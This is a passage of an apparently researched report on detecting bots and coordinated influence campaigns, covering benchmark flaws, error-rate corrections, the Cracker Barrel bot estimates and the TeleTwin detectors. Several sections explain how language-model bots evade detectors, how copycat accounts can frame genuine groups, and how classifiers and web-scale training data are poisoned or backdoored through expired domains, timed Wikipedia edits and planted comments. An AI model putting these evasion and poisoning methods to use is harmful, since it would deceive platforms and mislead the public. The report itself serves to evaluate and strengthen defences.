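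Detectors that used the network of replies did better in an experiment with bots run by a language model. In *BotSim*, Qiao, Li and colleagues (2024) simulated six Reddit news forums with data from 1,907 real users and added 1,000 bots run by GPT-4o mini. They gave the bots human-like posting statistics and let the model choose which posts to answer. Calling every account human would have been right 66% of the time. A detector that read only the text was right 51% of the time. Detectors that used profile data scored 71% to 78%, and those that used the network of replies scored 73% to 90%. On a dataset from 2015, the same methods all scored between 95% and 99%.

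Even the 90% may not carry over to a live platform. The real users' posts had been recorded beforehand, so those users could not reply to the bots, and a network detector can pick up on a lack of human replies.

Attackers can also manipulate the network of connections between accounts. Bu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Individual Mimicry*, trained bots on chains of follows between real people. The bots then built links across 50 simulated communities instead of staying in small, isolated groups, and both text-based and network-based detectors did substantially worse. This was easy because the bots could follow one another. Getting real Aldmouth residents to follow them back would take longer, although an account that posted good local photos for six months would probably succeed.

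Bot detectors that use language models can also be manipulated. *Breaking and Defending LLM-Powered Social Media Bot Detection Systems* (2026) found that manipulated content reduced the accuracy of one such detector by about 35%.

### Datasets that made detection look easy

MIT researchers who wanted to study harmful information on Twitter first had to separate the bots from the people. They ran an off-the-shelf model on a public dataset and immediately got 99% accuracy. "We assumed we'd done something wrong," one of them, Zachary Schutzman, says in Walsh's article *Study finds bot detection software isn't as accurate as it seems*.

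Some datasets used to test bot detectors are too easy. *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* (Hays, Schutzman and colleagues, 2023) showed that checking whether an account had ever tweeted the word "earthquake" could separate bots from humans in a popular dataset with 98% accuracy. The human accounts came from an earlier project on natural disasters, so all of them had tweeted the word. On another dataset, checking whether an account was verified gave 82% accuracy, only five points below the best published model, because the people who built the dataset had automatically labelled verified accounts as human.

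A detector can learn accidental features of its training data and fail on other data. To test this, Hays and colleagues left out each of ten datasets in turn, trained a model on the other nine, and tested it on the one left out. They averaged the share of bots and the share of humans it identified correctly, so guessing would score 50%. The model scored between 52% and 57% on six of the datasets. It scored 77% or more on three, which they attribute to shared data or similar collection methods.

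Later work suggests this is still a problem. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) analysed a five-day experiment on a social network built for research. The experimenters recruited 225 people, 86 of whom participated actively, and added 80 bots. The bots had learned by trial and error, with rewards for influencing people and penalties when a detector suspended them.

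La Gatta and colleagues tested several language models and two detectors trained on older datasets, and found accuracies of 39% to 56%. One detector called every account a bot and was right 51% of the time, so about half of the accounts it scored must have been bots. None of the other tools did much better than chance. The participants' combined reports were 64.5% accurate, but only after La Gatta and colleagues gave more weight to people who had done well on these same accounts. Without that advantage, their accuracy was 58%. The participants left 38 of the 80 bots unreported.

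The detectors improved considerably after the researchers retrained them on labelled accounts from the experiment. For one language model, the F1 score, which combines precision and the true-positive rate on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.48 to 0.75. This suggests that retraining could help later in a campaign if someone has correctly labelled accounts from earlier in it.

A buyer could not have reliably avoided these problems in this experiment by running two tools and trusting them where they agreed. Most of the detectors agreed with one another only slightly more often than they would by chance. The one pair that agreed strongly did so because both called nearly every account a bot.

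### Change in behaviour as a signal

In *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation*, Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues (2026) examine how much an account's behaviour changes, rather than whether it behaves like a known bot. They write the account's history as a string of symbols, with different letters for posts, replies and reposts, and dots for long pauses. A second string records what the posts contain, such as text, links, hashtags or images.

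Ariyarathne and colleagues then cut the strings into segments and measure how far each segment differs from what came before. One measure uses file compression. If a new segment repeats an earlier pattern, a compression program can store the two together in little more space than one alone, so the distance is close to 0. If the two have nothing in common, it is close to 1. The researchers count how many of an account's distances fall into each of ten ranges, once for actions and once for content. The classifier uses only these 20 numbers, and labels an account by finding the known accounts with the most similar numbers.

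Human accounts mostly changed by a small, steady amount. Bots tended either to repeat themselves almost exactly or to change drastically, perhaps because somebody had given them a new purpose. The method reached an F1 score of 0.86 on 32,056 bots and 42,773 humans from older Twitter datasets. Botometer reached 0.92, but it used over 1,000 features, compared with 20 for this method.

The same 20 numbers also helped identify members of hidden campaigns. Across 32 campaigns, the mean F1 score was 0.88, against 0.76 for the best of three older methods, which looked for accounts posting at the same times. On fox8, two of the older methods did better, scoring 0.99 against 0.94 for behaviour change.

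These results are promising, but the datasets raise the same doubts as before. Almost half of the human accounts were celebrities, and almost half of the bots came from a single collection of accounts that posted links to pornography. A classifier can score well largely by telling those two groups apart. However, the human accounts showed similar patterns of change in every dataset, which quirks in how the accounts were collected would not easily explain. In the campaign tests, the classifier judged each account using the labels of all the other accounts in the same campaign. An analyst facing a new campaign would not have those labels, and old campaigns may not be a good substitute because the patterns differed from one campaign to the next.

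Ariyarathne and colleagues did not test the method against someone trying to evade it. An operator who copied the order and timing of a real person's posts would also copy that person's pattern of change. The signal could still be very useful against less careful operators. The Operation Overload account that was silent for nine years before it began planting fakes would stand out at once, but so would an Aldmouth pensioner who returned after nine years to complain about the reservoir. Somebody is most likely to run the tool during a local scandal, when many genuine people change their behaviour in the same week.

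### From flagged accounts to a share of fakes

The share of accounts that a tool flags in a conversation is a poor estimate of the share that are fake. Suppose 100,000 accounts are discussing a topic and 5% of them are fake. The tool catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 10% of the genuine accounts. It flags 4,500 fake accounts and 9,500 genuine ones, or 14% of the total, and only 32% of the flagged accounts are fake.

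If the error rates are known, an analyst can correct the total:

share of fakes = (share flagged − false-positive rate) ÷ (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

In this example, the correction gives (0.14 − 0.10) ÷ (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.05, which is the true share of fake accounts. It does not show which 4,500 of the 14,000 flagged accounts are fake, so it cannot justify naming or suspending any of them.

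The correction also works only while the error rates stay the same. If the operators learn to evade the tool and the true-positive rate drops to 50% without anyone noticing, the tool flags 12% of accounts and the correction gives an estimate of 2.5% fake. The analyst would report that the number of fakes had halved, when it had not changed.

| Situation (100,000 accounts, 5,000 fake) | Fakes flagged | Genuine accounts flagged | Share flagged | Precision | Corrected estimate |
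|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool works as tested | 4,500 | 9,500 | 14% | 32% | 5% |
| True-positive rate falls to 50% | 2,500 | 9,500 | 12% | 21% | 2.5% |
| False-positive rate rises to 15% | 4,500 | 14,250 | 18.75% | 24% | 10.9% |

The last row shows the opposite attack, like the planted protest text in Aldmouth. Raising the false-positive rate by five percentage points more than doubles the estimate, because there are 19 genuine accounts for every fake one. Making a genuine movement look fake can therefore take a much smaller change in the tool's error rates than hiding a fake one.

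The remedy is to keep measuring the tool's error rates on accounts from the conversation itself, including some that it did not flag. In the example, a random sample of 500 unflagged accounts would contain about three fakes while the tool works as tested, and about 14 after the operators learn to avoid it. Reviewers would still have to recognise those fakes, which can be difficult. Qiao and colleagues cite an earlier test in which human reviewers correctly labelled fewer than 24% of one sophisticated kind of spam bot, and Yang and Menczer doubted that even experts could easily identify a fox8 account on its own.

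Yang and Menczer also encountered the base-rate problem in practice. To detect accounts like those in fox8, they averaged the scores that OpenAI's tool for spotting machine-written text gave to each account's tweets. This method reached an F1 score of 0.84 on a dataset with equal numbers of bots and humans. When they ran it on 1,986 randomly chosen Twitter accounts, it labelled 815 (41%) as bots. They checked the 250 highest-scoring accounts by hand, and only a few looked suspicious. Many of the others had posted only one or two very short tweets, and phrases such as "thank you" and "amen" got high scores.

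### The Cracker Barrel estimates

On 19 August 2025 the American restaurant chain Cracker Barrel introduced a plainer logo, then went back to the old one about a week later after an angry reaction online. At least three companies then estimated how much of the reaction was fake. Two, PeakMetrics and Cyabra, sell tools for this kind of analysis. The third was a Washington, D.C. consultancy that Cracker Barrel had hired. Its findings appeared in a Wall Street Journal passage quoted by investingLive.

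| Company | Estimate | What the percentage measures | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| PeakMetrics | 44.5% | Posts in a sample of 52,000 from X | First 24 hours |
| PeakMetrics | 24% | About two million posts on X | 19 August to 5 September |
| Consultancy | 32% to 37% | Online activity criticising the company | The days after the announcement |
| Cyabra | 21% | Profiles in the conversation, mainly on X | Not stated exactly |

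The figures measure different things, since Cyabra counted profiles and PeakMetrics counted posts. If 21% of profiles were fake and each posted three times as often as a genuine one, the fake profiles would have written about 44% of the posts. That posting rate is plausible, since PeakMetrics says some accounts repeated the same boycott message 10 to 20 times. The period also matters, as PeakMetrics' figure drops by almost half when it covers two and a half weeks instead of one day.

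The consultancy counted only posts that criticised the company, so its percentage has a different denominator. It also described the activity as "fueled by fake accounts", which might include replies from genuine people to a fake post.

Different definitions account for more of the gap. According to Gizmodo's *Cracker Barrel Outrage Was Almost Certainly Driven by Bots, Researchers Say*, PeakMetrics counted every post that its tool rated as at least likely to be bot activity. A stricter threshold would have given a lower number. Cyabra counted fake profiles, which could include some that people run by hand.

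Coverage soon dropped the uncertainty. Carter (2025), in *The Scoop*, a column for public relations staff, opened by reporting that about half of the outcry was fake. But the 44.5% figure covered all sampled posts about the company, including any that defended the logo or joked about it. PeakMetrics says that people started the complaints and bots amplified them.

None of these published reports gives a false-positive rate or a list of flagged accounts that outsiders could check, so all the estimates remain vendors' claims. Cyabra says only that it analysed "thousands of profiles". The missing error rates could matter more than the differences in units. If Cyabra's tool catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 2% of genuine profiles, a flagged share of 21% means that about 22% of profiles were fake. With the same catch rate, the fake share falls to about 14% if the tool wrongly flags 10% of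 genuine profiles, and to about 1% if it wrongly flags 20%.

Cyabra's claim about the effect on the company is weaker still. *How Fake Profiles Amplified Cracker Barrel's $100M Logo Crisis* notes that the share price fell 10.5% while fake activity was at its peak, and treats this as evidence that manipulation causes financial damage. But the new logo could have upset investors and attracted bots at the same time. Cyabra attributes hundreds of posts and comments to the fake profiles, along with 3,268 engagements from genuine profiles, which is very little in a conversation of two million posts.

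Marketing Brew reports that when the clothing brand American Eagle ran a controversial advertisement the same summer, PeakMetrics attributed nearly 44% of the unfavourable posts and about 36% of the favourable ones to likely bots. Bots may really have been that active on both sides, but a tool that wrongly flags a third of ordinary posts would produce similar numbers. PeakMetrics' figures can go lower, however, as the 24% for the longer Cracker Barrel period shows. A buyer can test this by asking the vendor to run the same tool, at the same threshold, on a conversation that nobody would bother to manipulate, such as one about a regional baking contest. If the tool flags 30% of those posts, most of the 44.5% may be false positives too.

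## Detecting coordination between accounts

The fox8 accounts looked ordinary individually, but they followed and replied to one another far more than strangers would. Coordination detectors look for patterns like that, so they can find a group without first determining whether any single account is a bot. Many build on the method in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (2020), which assumes that genuine users act more or less independently and treats a surprising lack of independence as evidence of coordination.

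### How detectors link accounts

An analyst first chooses what to compare, such as text, links, hashtags, reposts or posting times. The software then compares every pair of accounts and weights the tie between them by how much they have in common. It drops the weak ties and searches the rest for dense groups, which are sets of accounts with many strong ties to one another and few to anyone else.

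Simply counting matches picks out the wrong accounts. Two newspapers that cover the same council will publish many similar posts because they report the same events. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, ran into this problem on the messaging app Telegram, where their first tests ranked large genuine channels above the campaign channels they had planted. They corrected for it by taking each channel's output into account:

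tie weight = matching pairs of posts ÷ √(first channel's posts × second channel's posts)

Suppose two news outlets have published 3,000 posts each, with 60 matching pairs between them. Their tie is 60 ÷ 3,000, or 0.02. Two campaign channels with 150 posts each and 40 matching pairs have a tie of 40 ÷ 150, or about 0.27.

A channel's score is the sum of its five strongest ties, so a campaign channel with five partners like this scores about 1.3. It would stand out among the real channels that Antonakaki and Ioannidis measured over one week, of which half scored below 0.14 and only a tenth scored above 0.44.

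The campaign's operators can lower the score by publishing more. If each channel adds 490 unrelated posts, for a total of 640, each tie falls to about 0.06 and the channel's score falls to 0.31. More than a tenth of the real channels would then look more suspicious than the campaign. A language model can write the extra posts for almost nothing, though readers may stop reading a channel that buries its message under them.

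Dividing by volume is only a rough correction. *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior integrating evidence from multiple indicators* (Silva, Pote and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates how similar two accounts would be by chance. In effect, the method shuffles which account shared which item, keeping each account as busy and each item as popular as before, and counts how often a shuffled pair is at least as similar as the real one. In data from a Cuban campaign, two pairs of accounts had almost the same hashtag similarity, about 0.74. Chance would produce a similarity at least that high less than 1% of the time for the quieter pair and more than 90% of the time for the busier one. A tool with a fixed similarity threshold would have flagged both pairs or neither.

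Even with this correction, results varied widely across the nine Twitter campaigns that Silva and colleagues tested. They used AUC, the same ranking measure as Katyal, in which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best version averaged about 0.75, but it scored 1.0 on a Venezuelan campaign and 0.34 on an Iranian one, where the genuine accounts looked more coordinated than the campaign accounts. The test also left out about half of the campaign accounts because they had shared too little for a meaningful comparison. An operator could exploit this by spreading the same posts over more accounts.

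A campaign can also become harder to detect when its content is popular. *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) gives less weight to things that many accounts share. If two accounts post the same link at the same moment, this adds 1 to the strength of their tie when nobody else has used the link, and 0.01 when 99 others have. The weighting is sensible, since sharing the day's biggest story is not evidence of coordination, but it also weakens the ties between a campaign's accounts as real people share its link.

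### The TeleTwin benchmark

Researchers rarely know for certain which real channels belong to a campaign, so Antonakaki and Ioannidis created artificial campaigns. They collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels covering the conflicts between Israel and Gaza and between Iran and Israel, from March to August 2025. They added invented channels to this data without posting anything on Telegram.

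Each campaign had 5, 10 or 20 channels. A language model gave every channel the style of a real one and wrote ten ordinary posts a day as cover. In most campaigns it also wrote four posts a day pushing a false story, for instance that a made-up relief group was diverting aid convoys. The channels copied the story word for word, reworded it, split it between English and Russian, or retold it in their own voices. They posted within five minutes of one another or over six hours, with or without a shared link. Some campaigns ran during a calm fortnight and others during the first two weeks of the June 2025 war between Iran and Israel. The researchers generated each of the 20 combinations three times.

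Five detectors then ranked all the channels. The first three looked for identical text, identical links, and channels that repeatedly posted in the same two-minute slots. The fourth looked for similar words. The fifth compared embeddings that place English and Russian texts in the same space, so it could match a post with its translation. The table gives each detector's AUC for some of the ten-channel campaigns, and the last column gives the number of campaign channels among the ten that the embedding detector ranked highest.

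| Campaign | Same text | Same link | Same timing | Similar words | Similar meaning | Campaign channels in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied, posted together | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 10 |
| Reworded, posted together | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 10 |
| Reworded, spread over six hours | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 10 |
| Same, with a shared link | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 10 |
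| Own voices, spread out, during the war | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 8.7 |
| Reworded, spread out, vague story, one post a day | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 1.0 |
| Own voices, spread out, vague story, one post a day | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.3 |

The first three detectors each caught one habit, and an operator with a language model can drop all three with no drawback. Scores below 0.5 mean that the campaign looked less coordinated than the genuine channels, probably because genuine channels sometimes post identical text and a carefully reworded campaign doesn't.

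The embedding detector did far better, finding every campaign that posted the story four times a day, including bilingual campaigns and those with only five channels. The cover posts may have helped it a little, since the same model wrote them all from the same day's headlines, and Antonakaki and Ioannidis acknowledge that these posts may be less varied than real ones. But campaigns that posted the story once a day used the same kind of cover posts and mostly went undetected, so similarity between cover posts cannot explain most of the detector's success.

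Even an AUC of 0.94 for one of those quiet campaigns is not much use to an analyst, because it means about 12 of the 195 genuine channels rank above the average campaign channel, enough to fill the top ten. For the quiet campaign in the channels' own voices, about 25 do.

Posting once a day cuts the campaign's output by three quarters. The operator could restore that output by running 40 channels instead of ten. The extra channels would probably not raise the score much, because it counts only a channel's five strongest ties. Antonakaki and Ioannidis did not test a campaign of that size.

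### Which genuine channels the detectors flagged

An analyst can catch a quiet campaign by lowering the detection threshold, but this also flags more genuine channels. To find eight of the ten channels in the quietest campaign, the embedding detector had to flag 16.6% of the genuine ones, or about 32 of 195. Only one in five flagged channels would belong to the campaign. For campaigns that posted four times a day, the detector flagged at most 0.3% of genuine channels.

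The errors were spread very unevenly across types of channel. At the lower threshold, the detector flagged 30% of the channels that Antonakaki and Ioannidis classed as alternative geopolitics, 29% of open-source intelligence channels and 27% of Iran-aligned channels. It flagged 16% of pro-Russian channels, 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and no Israeli ones. The detector for similar words had a different bias, flagging 62.5% of Israeli channels and 8% of Palestinian and Arab ones during the war.

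The 62.5% figure represents five of only eight Israeli channels, so the exact rates mean little. Still, these results are a good reason to ask a vendor for error rates by community, because an overall rate would hide the differences. Antonakaki and Ioannidis attribute the errors to repetition. Channels that relay the same news agencies or echo the same state outlets publish similar posts without any secret arrangement.

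The benchmark has other limits, most of them listed in the paper. The planted channels had only two weeks of history, while real operators often use older accounts and can change tactics when platforms remove their accounts. The data covers only English and Russian, which leaves out the large Israeli channels that publish in Hebrew. The researchers also assigned the political labels themselves, and some channels might dispute theirs.

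### Why the detectors failed in a simulation

Antonakaki and Ioannidis used the same data to build a simulation, also called TeleTwin. A language model plays 100 of the channels, using examples of each one's real posts, and the news comes from the real messages of 20 state-affiliated channels. They wanted to see what would happen when ordinary channels could read and respond to a campaign's posts.

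None of the five detectors worked on the simulated channels. The embedding detector's AUC was between 0.57 and 0.61, and to catch 80% of the campaign it had to flag 62 to 72 of the 120 other channels. The detectors failed mainly because the simulated channels were too alike. Even without a campaign, their median coordination score was 6.1, about 40 times the 0.14 of their real counterparts, because one model wrote for all of them in response to the same news. The campaign channels also published about 45 cover posts a day instead of ten, which would have weakened the ties between them anyway.

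A vendor who tests a detector only on simulated posts could therefore get a badly misleading result. Antonakaki and Ioannidis also warn that real platforms may become more like the simulation as people write more of their posts with language models. That seems plausible, but people use different models and write about different things, so a 40-fold change is unlikely.

In some runs, the researchers had a few ordinary channels follow each campaign channel. These followers rarely forwarded the campaign's posts, but some retold its story in their own words. In each of the two runs with a reworded campaign, 15 ordinary channels did this, and the detector flagged 11 of them. No channel retold the story when the campaign had no followers.

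Antonakaki and Ioannidis conclude that channels persuaded by a campaign are among those most likely to be mistaken for its members. This makes sense, because persuaded people post what the campaign posts. But these runs are weak evidence for it, since the detector also flagged about half of the ordinary channels that had not retold the story.

### Campaigns run by language-model agents

Operators may not need to write a plan for their accounts to follow. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Ye and colleagues, 2025) simulated a social network of 50 accounts, all run by language models. Ten had instructions to promote a political candidate and a hashtag. The other 40 had profiles based on real Twitter users, half sympathetic to the campaign's message and half opposed.

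The researchers tried three arrangements. In one, the ten campaign agents knew only their goal. In another, they also knew who their teammates were. In the last, they met every five rounds to review their results and vote on what to do next. The agents that knew their teammates coordinated almost as much as those that met and voted. They reposted the same content, replied to each other more warmly and converged on similar messages, although no human had told them how to cooperate.

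This should make such a campaign easier to find, since its accounts form the kind of dense group that detectors look for. But the agents were not instructed to avoid detection. La Gatta and colleagues studied bots that were penalised during training for getting suspended, and most detectors did little better than chance against them. An operator could give a coordinated team the same incentive.

Coordinated accounts can also adapt as they go. *MoltGraph* (2026), a dataset for studying coordinated agents on the social network Moltbook, assumes a black-box attacker who changes the timing, group size and targets depending on which posts stay up and attract replies.

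### Making genuine people look coordinated

Genuine groups can resemble a campaign even when nobody is trying to frame them. In *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis*, Vargas, Emami and Traynor (2020) trained a classifier on ten Twitter campaigns and four genuine communities, including members of the US Congress and the UK Parliament. Its precision was 98.5% on new activity from campaigns and communities in its training data, but only about 60% on ones that were not. On three of the ten days when it most often mistook a genuine community for a campaign, politicians were reacting to a shared event: the State of the Union address on one day, a national emergency declaration on another and Remembrance Sunday on the third.

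Activists are at particular risk of being wrongly flagged because their work involves organising. In *The Spread of Propaganda by Coordinated Communities on Social Media* (2021), one of the most tightly coordinated communities consisted of protesters. A method that judged communities by coordination alone would have classified them as malicious.

Comparing suspect accounts with genuine users can overturn a finding of coordination. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of Inter-state Coordination amongst State-backed Information Operations*, reported that campaigns from thirteen states were deliberately interacting with each other on Twitter. Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interaction Patterns*, compared campaign accounts with ordinary users who had discussed the same topics at the same time. They found no pair of states whose accounts were significantly more connected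 than the ordinary users were. Qatar's campaign and the one run from Egypt and the United Arab Emirates had looked suspicious, but chance alone would produce a difference like theirs about half the time. This removes most of the support for the original claim, though it does not prove that no states cooperated, and the comparison data covered only some of the known campaigns.

Bots have also followed and retweeted genuine people. In August 2017, after the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab had exposed a network of bots, over 108,000 accounts retweeted a post that recommended the lab's work. *#BotSpot* (Nimmo, 2017) describes how the lab's staff guessed that certain words triggered the bots, posted those words and got more than 500 retweets in nine minutes. Other people, including a NATO spokeswoman, also attracted the bots when they used the words. Krebs (2017), a cybersecurity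 reporter, gained almost 12,000 followers overnight.

According to The Daily Beast's *How a Bot Army Probably Got Me Kicked Off Twitter*, journalist Joseph Cox had reported on the bots, then gained about 300 followers and 1,300 retweets, many apparently from automated accounts. Twitter locked his account for a few hours. When it restored access, it told him by email that the account had got "caught up in one of these spam groups by mistake".

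This shows that a platform can mistake a genuine user for a member of a spam network during a wave of bot activity, but not that anybody planned the mistake. The BBC reported that experts had suggested the bots might be trying to get opponents suspended, but a researcher at the lab told The Daily Beast that she doubted they had any aim beyond showing off their reach and intimidating people. Twitter would not say on the record how the bots might have led to the restriction.

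The TeleTwin formula can be used to estimate how much copying a deliberate attack would take. Suppose an Aldmouth residents' group publishes 100 posts in a fortnight, and somebody sets up five accounts that each copy 40 of those posts within a few hours and publish nothing else. Each copycat's tie to the group is 40 ÷ √(100 × 40), or 0.63, which gives the residents a score of about 3.2. With only five accounts and 200 copied posts, the attacker has given the group more than twice the score of the campaign channel in the earlier example. The same attack would give a newspaper with 3,000 posts a score of only about 0.6, so groups that publish little are the easiest to frame.

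Getting residents to join in takes even less work. If two residents have each posted four times, and one of those posts is the same ready-made protest text, their tie is 1 ÷ 4, or 0.25, almost as strong as the campaign's 0.27. A minimum number of posts per account, like the one Silva and colleagues used, would keep these residents from being flagged, but the tool would also miss the campaign's least active accounts.

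These two attacks are calculations, not experiments. Neither Antonakaki and Ioannidis nor Silva and colleagues tested a detector against someone trying to frame a genuine group. A real tool might also have other safeguards, such as ignoring newly created accounts.

### Comparing the defences

Combining several signals helps most when an attacker has to evade each one separately. Identical text, shared links and timing are a poor combination, because the TeleTwin campaigns evaded all three at once without posting less.

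Iannucci and colleagues keep each kind of signal in its own layer of the network and then look for groups across the layers, so an attacker cannot hide a pattern in hashtags by liking thousands of random posts. They compared 20 methods on 26 labelled datasets, using a measure that rewards large groups made up mostly of campaign accounts. Their method had the best average rank, 3.12, but one that used only synchronised mentions was close behind at 3.38. The main advantage of combining layers is that analysts don't have to guess which signal a campaign will leave. However, the method puts every account into a group, even accounts that aren't coordinating with anyone, so being in a group is not evidence of coordination.

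Measuring a campaign's effect before examining the accounts gives a more independent signal. *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* (Guo, Hu and Zhang, 2026) first measures how far a product's ratings have moved from their usual distribution, then looks for accounts that keep appearing where ratings have shifted. In a test with fake ratings planted among real Amazon reviews, adding this signal to one based on accounts acting together raised the AUC from 0.750 to 0.874.

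An attacker can evade the new signal by not reusing accounts. The signal had an AUC of 0.797 when each planted account rated 16 products, but did no better than chance when each rated only one. Posting 600 fake ratings takes 75 accounts at eight ratings each, and 600 accounts at one rating each. The defence therefore forces the attacker to use more accounts but doesn't stop the attack. It also requires a reliable picture of what is normal, which may be hard to find for a political conversation during a scandal.

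Account history helps distinguish genuine groups from copycats. A residents' group with years of local posts is easy to tell from five accounts created last week, unless the attacker has obtained old accounts. Recent behaviour is less reliable. Ariyarathne and colleagues cite studies in which coordinated accounts adjusted their posting intervals and imitated the language of genuine communities.

Another way to detect coordination is to look for influence between accounts. *Adaptive Causal Coordination Detection for Social Media* (Ding, Han and Wang, 2026) describes a system that tests whether one account's past activity helps to reconstruct another's, and asks people to label the accounts it classifies with the least confidence. On data from a known Russian operation on Twitter, the system reached an F1 score of 87.3%, compared with 75.8% for the best older method. The paper does not test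 the system against attackers trying to fool it.

The direction of influence could badly mislead analysts in a copycat attack. The residents post first and the copycats follow, so a tool that looks for leaders would put the residents at the head of the network. Accounts that follow a campaign's lead are also hard to judge, because they may belong to its members or to people who simply believe it. Direction can help show how a story spread, but analysts should not use it to decide who is guilty.

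Human review is still necessary because software is much better at finding coordination than at judging it. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) notes that researchers have had only limited success in separating authentic from inauthentic coordination, or harmless from harmful. Iannucci and colleagues leave it to an analyst to distinguish a malicious campaign from a grassroots one.

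Reviewers can start by removing the newest and most suspicious accounts and running the analysis again. If the residents are no longer linked to anyone, the copycats created the group. If the residents are still linked to one another, reviewers should read what they have in common and look for an innocent source, such as a protest letter on a public website.

How long this takes depends on the threshold. In the quietest TeleTwin campaign, reviewers would have had about 40 flagged channels to read, a manageable number. If a detector flagged the same share of Aldmouth's 9,900 genuine accounts, they would have more than 1,600 to read.

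## Learning from labels and ratings that outsiders can influence

Reviewers' decisions about flagged accounts often become training examples for the next version of a detector. If a copycat attack fools the reviewers, the new version may repeat their mistake on residents whom nobody has copied. An attacker who influences labels can therefore change the tool's verdicts months later.

### Where labels come from

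Few tool makers write all the labels their classifiers learn from. The table lists the usual sources of labels and how outsiders can influence each one. It includes scraped text because language models learn by predicting the words in it, so those words serve as labels.

| Source | Who decides | How an outsider can influence it |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-checks | Professional fact-checkers | Sending them stories, which affects what they check more than what they conclude |
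| Platform takedowns | The platform's staff and software | Making genuine accounts look like part of a spam network |
| User reports | Any user | Getting many people or accounts to report the same target |
| Crowd ratings | Volunteers who meet the platform's conditions | Running accounts that qualify as raters |
| Scraped text | Anyone who can write on a web page | Buying expired web addresses, editing open encyclopedias or posting comments |

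Fact-checks are the hardest to corrupt, but they are not entirely safe. Operation Overload got fact-checkers to debunk dozens of its fakes, though it changed none of their verdicts. A classifier trained on many such debunks could learn to treat their subject as a sign of falsehood, just as the word "earthquake" became a sign of a human account in one of the bot datasets. It might then flag accurate stories about that subject.

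Researchers also use existing labels to generate new ones. *Understanding the Humans Behind Online Misinformation* (2023) describes a classifier trained on 6,962 examples from two public datasets and then used to label about 6.09 million political tweets, or almost 900 for each original example. The researchers counted a tweet as misinformation only if it scored at least 0.9, which excludes doubtful cases but still lets through mistakes the classifier made with high confidence. Errors in the first few thousand labels carry over to the millions generated from them, so a buyer who asks a vendor where its labels come from should ask about that original set.

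### Poisoning a classifier

In label flipping, the crudest kind of data poisoning, an attacker gets wrong labels into the training data. According to *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), researchers generally use it to study a broad loss of quality. A backdoor makes the model fail only on posts that contain a planted pattern, called a trigger, such as a rare phrase. The model may do well on all other posts, so an ordinary accuracy test can miss the problem.

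An attacker can also do damage when all the labels are correct. Suppose a classifier learns from 1,000 Aldmouth accounts, 40 of which link to the residents' group's website. Only five of those 40 are fake, so the classifier learns that accounts linking to the site are usually genuine. The attacker then sets up 50 crude bots that share the same links, and reviewers correctly label them all as fake. The bots make up less than 5% of the training data but more than half of the accounts linking to the site. Of those 90 accounts, 55 (61%) are now fake, so the classifier may start flagging residents for linking to their own group.

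Two papers have examined this sort of targeted attack on misinformation classifiers. In *Adversarial Data Poisoning for Fake News Detection*, Siciliano, Maiano and colleagues (2023) considered a detector that keeps learning from new articles. Their attacker wants it to misjudge a particular story but cannot edit that story, so plants other articles in the training data. Somebody who wanted the tool to flag an accurate newspaper article about the reservoir contract would be in this position. In the first experiments, on logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier, vulnerability varied with the complexity of the model and the type of attack.

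*Claim-Guided Textual Backdoor Attack for Practical Applications* (2024) describes a backdoor triggered by the claim itself, so a campaign would not need to add an odd phrase to its posts. The researchers tested this on classifiers for COVID-19 fake news, misinformation and political stance, trying to flip the verdict on a cluster of related sentences. Flipping "fake" to "real" would get a false story past moderation, and the reverse would suppress a true one.

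### Web pages changed before a scrape

Most tools also rely on models that other companies trained on text and images from the web. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that outsiders could add material to datasets of this kind cheaply and with some certainty.

Their first attack exploited the fact that many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images afresh. If the owner of an address lets it expire, anyone can buy it and put up a different image. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of either of two popular datasets. Carlini and colleagues bought some expired addresses, served no images from them, and counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. In a separate test on their own computers, replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of a dataset, made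 a model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time. They looked for signs that anyone had already carried out the attack and found none.

Their second attack concerned Wikipedia, whose volunteers usually revert vandalism quickly. People train models on periodic copies of the encyclopedia, and its articles were copied in a predictable order. A bad edit made just before an article was copied would stay in the copy even if a volunteer reverted it minutes later. The researchers made no edits, but estimated from past ones that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles. They added that blocks and limits on editing would probably prevent an attack on that scale. In the other languages they studied, the median was 8.2% and the highest figure was 25.3%, partly because smaller encyclopedias take less time to copy, which makes the timing easier to predict.

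An attacker does not need to own or edit a page if it accepts comments. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a planted comment would reach a model's training data. They found comments on 3.4% of the pages in a large web archive. When they replaced some of those comments with their own text, on stored copies rather than live sites, 71.9% survived the conversion of the page to plain text. Of those, 5.5% survived the filters that remove foreign-language and low-quality pages:

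0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

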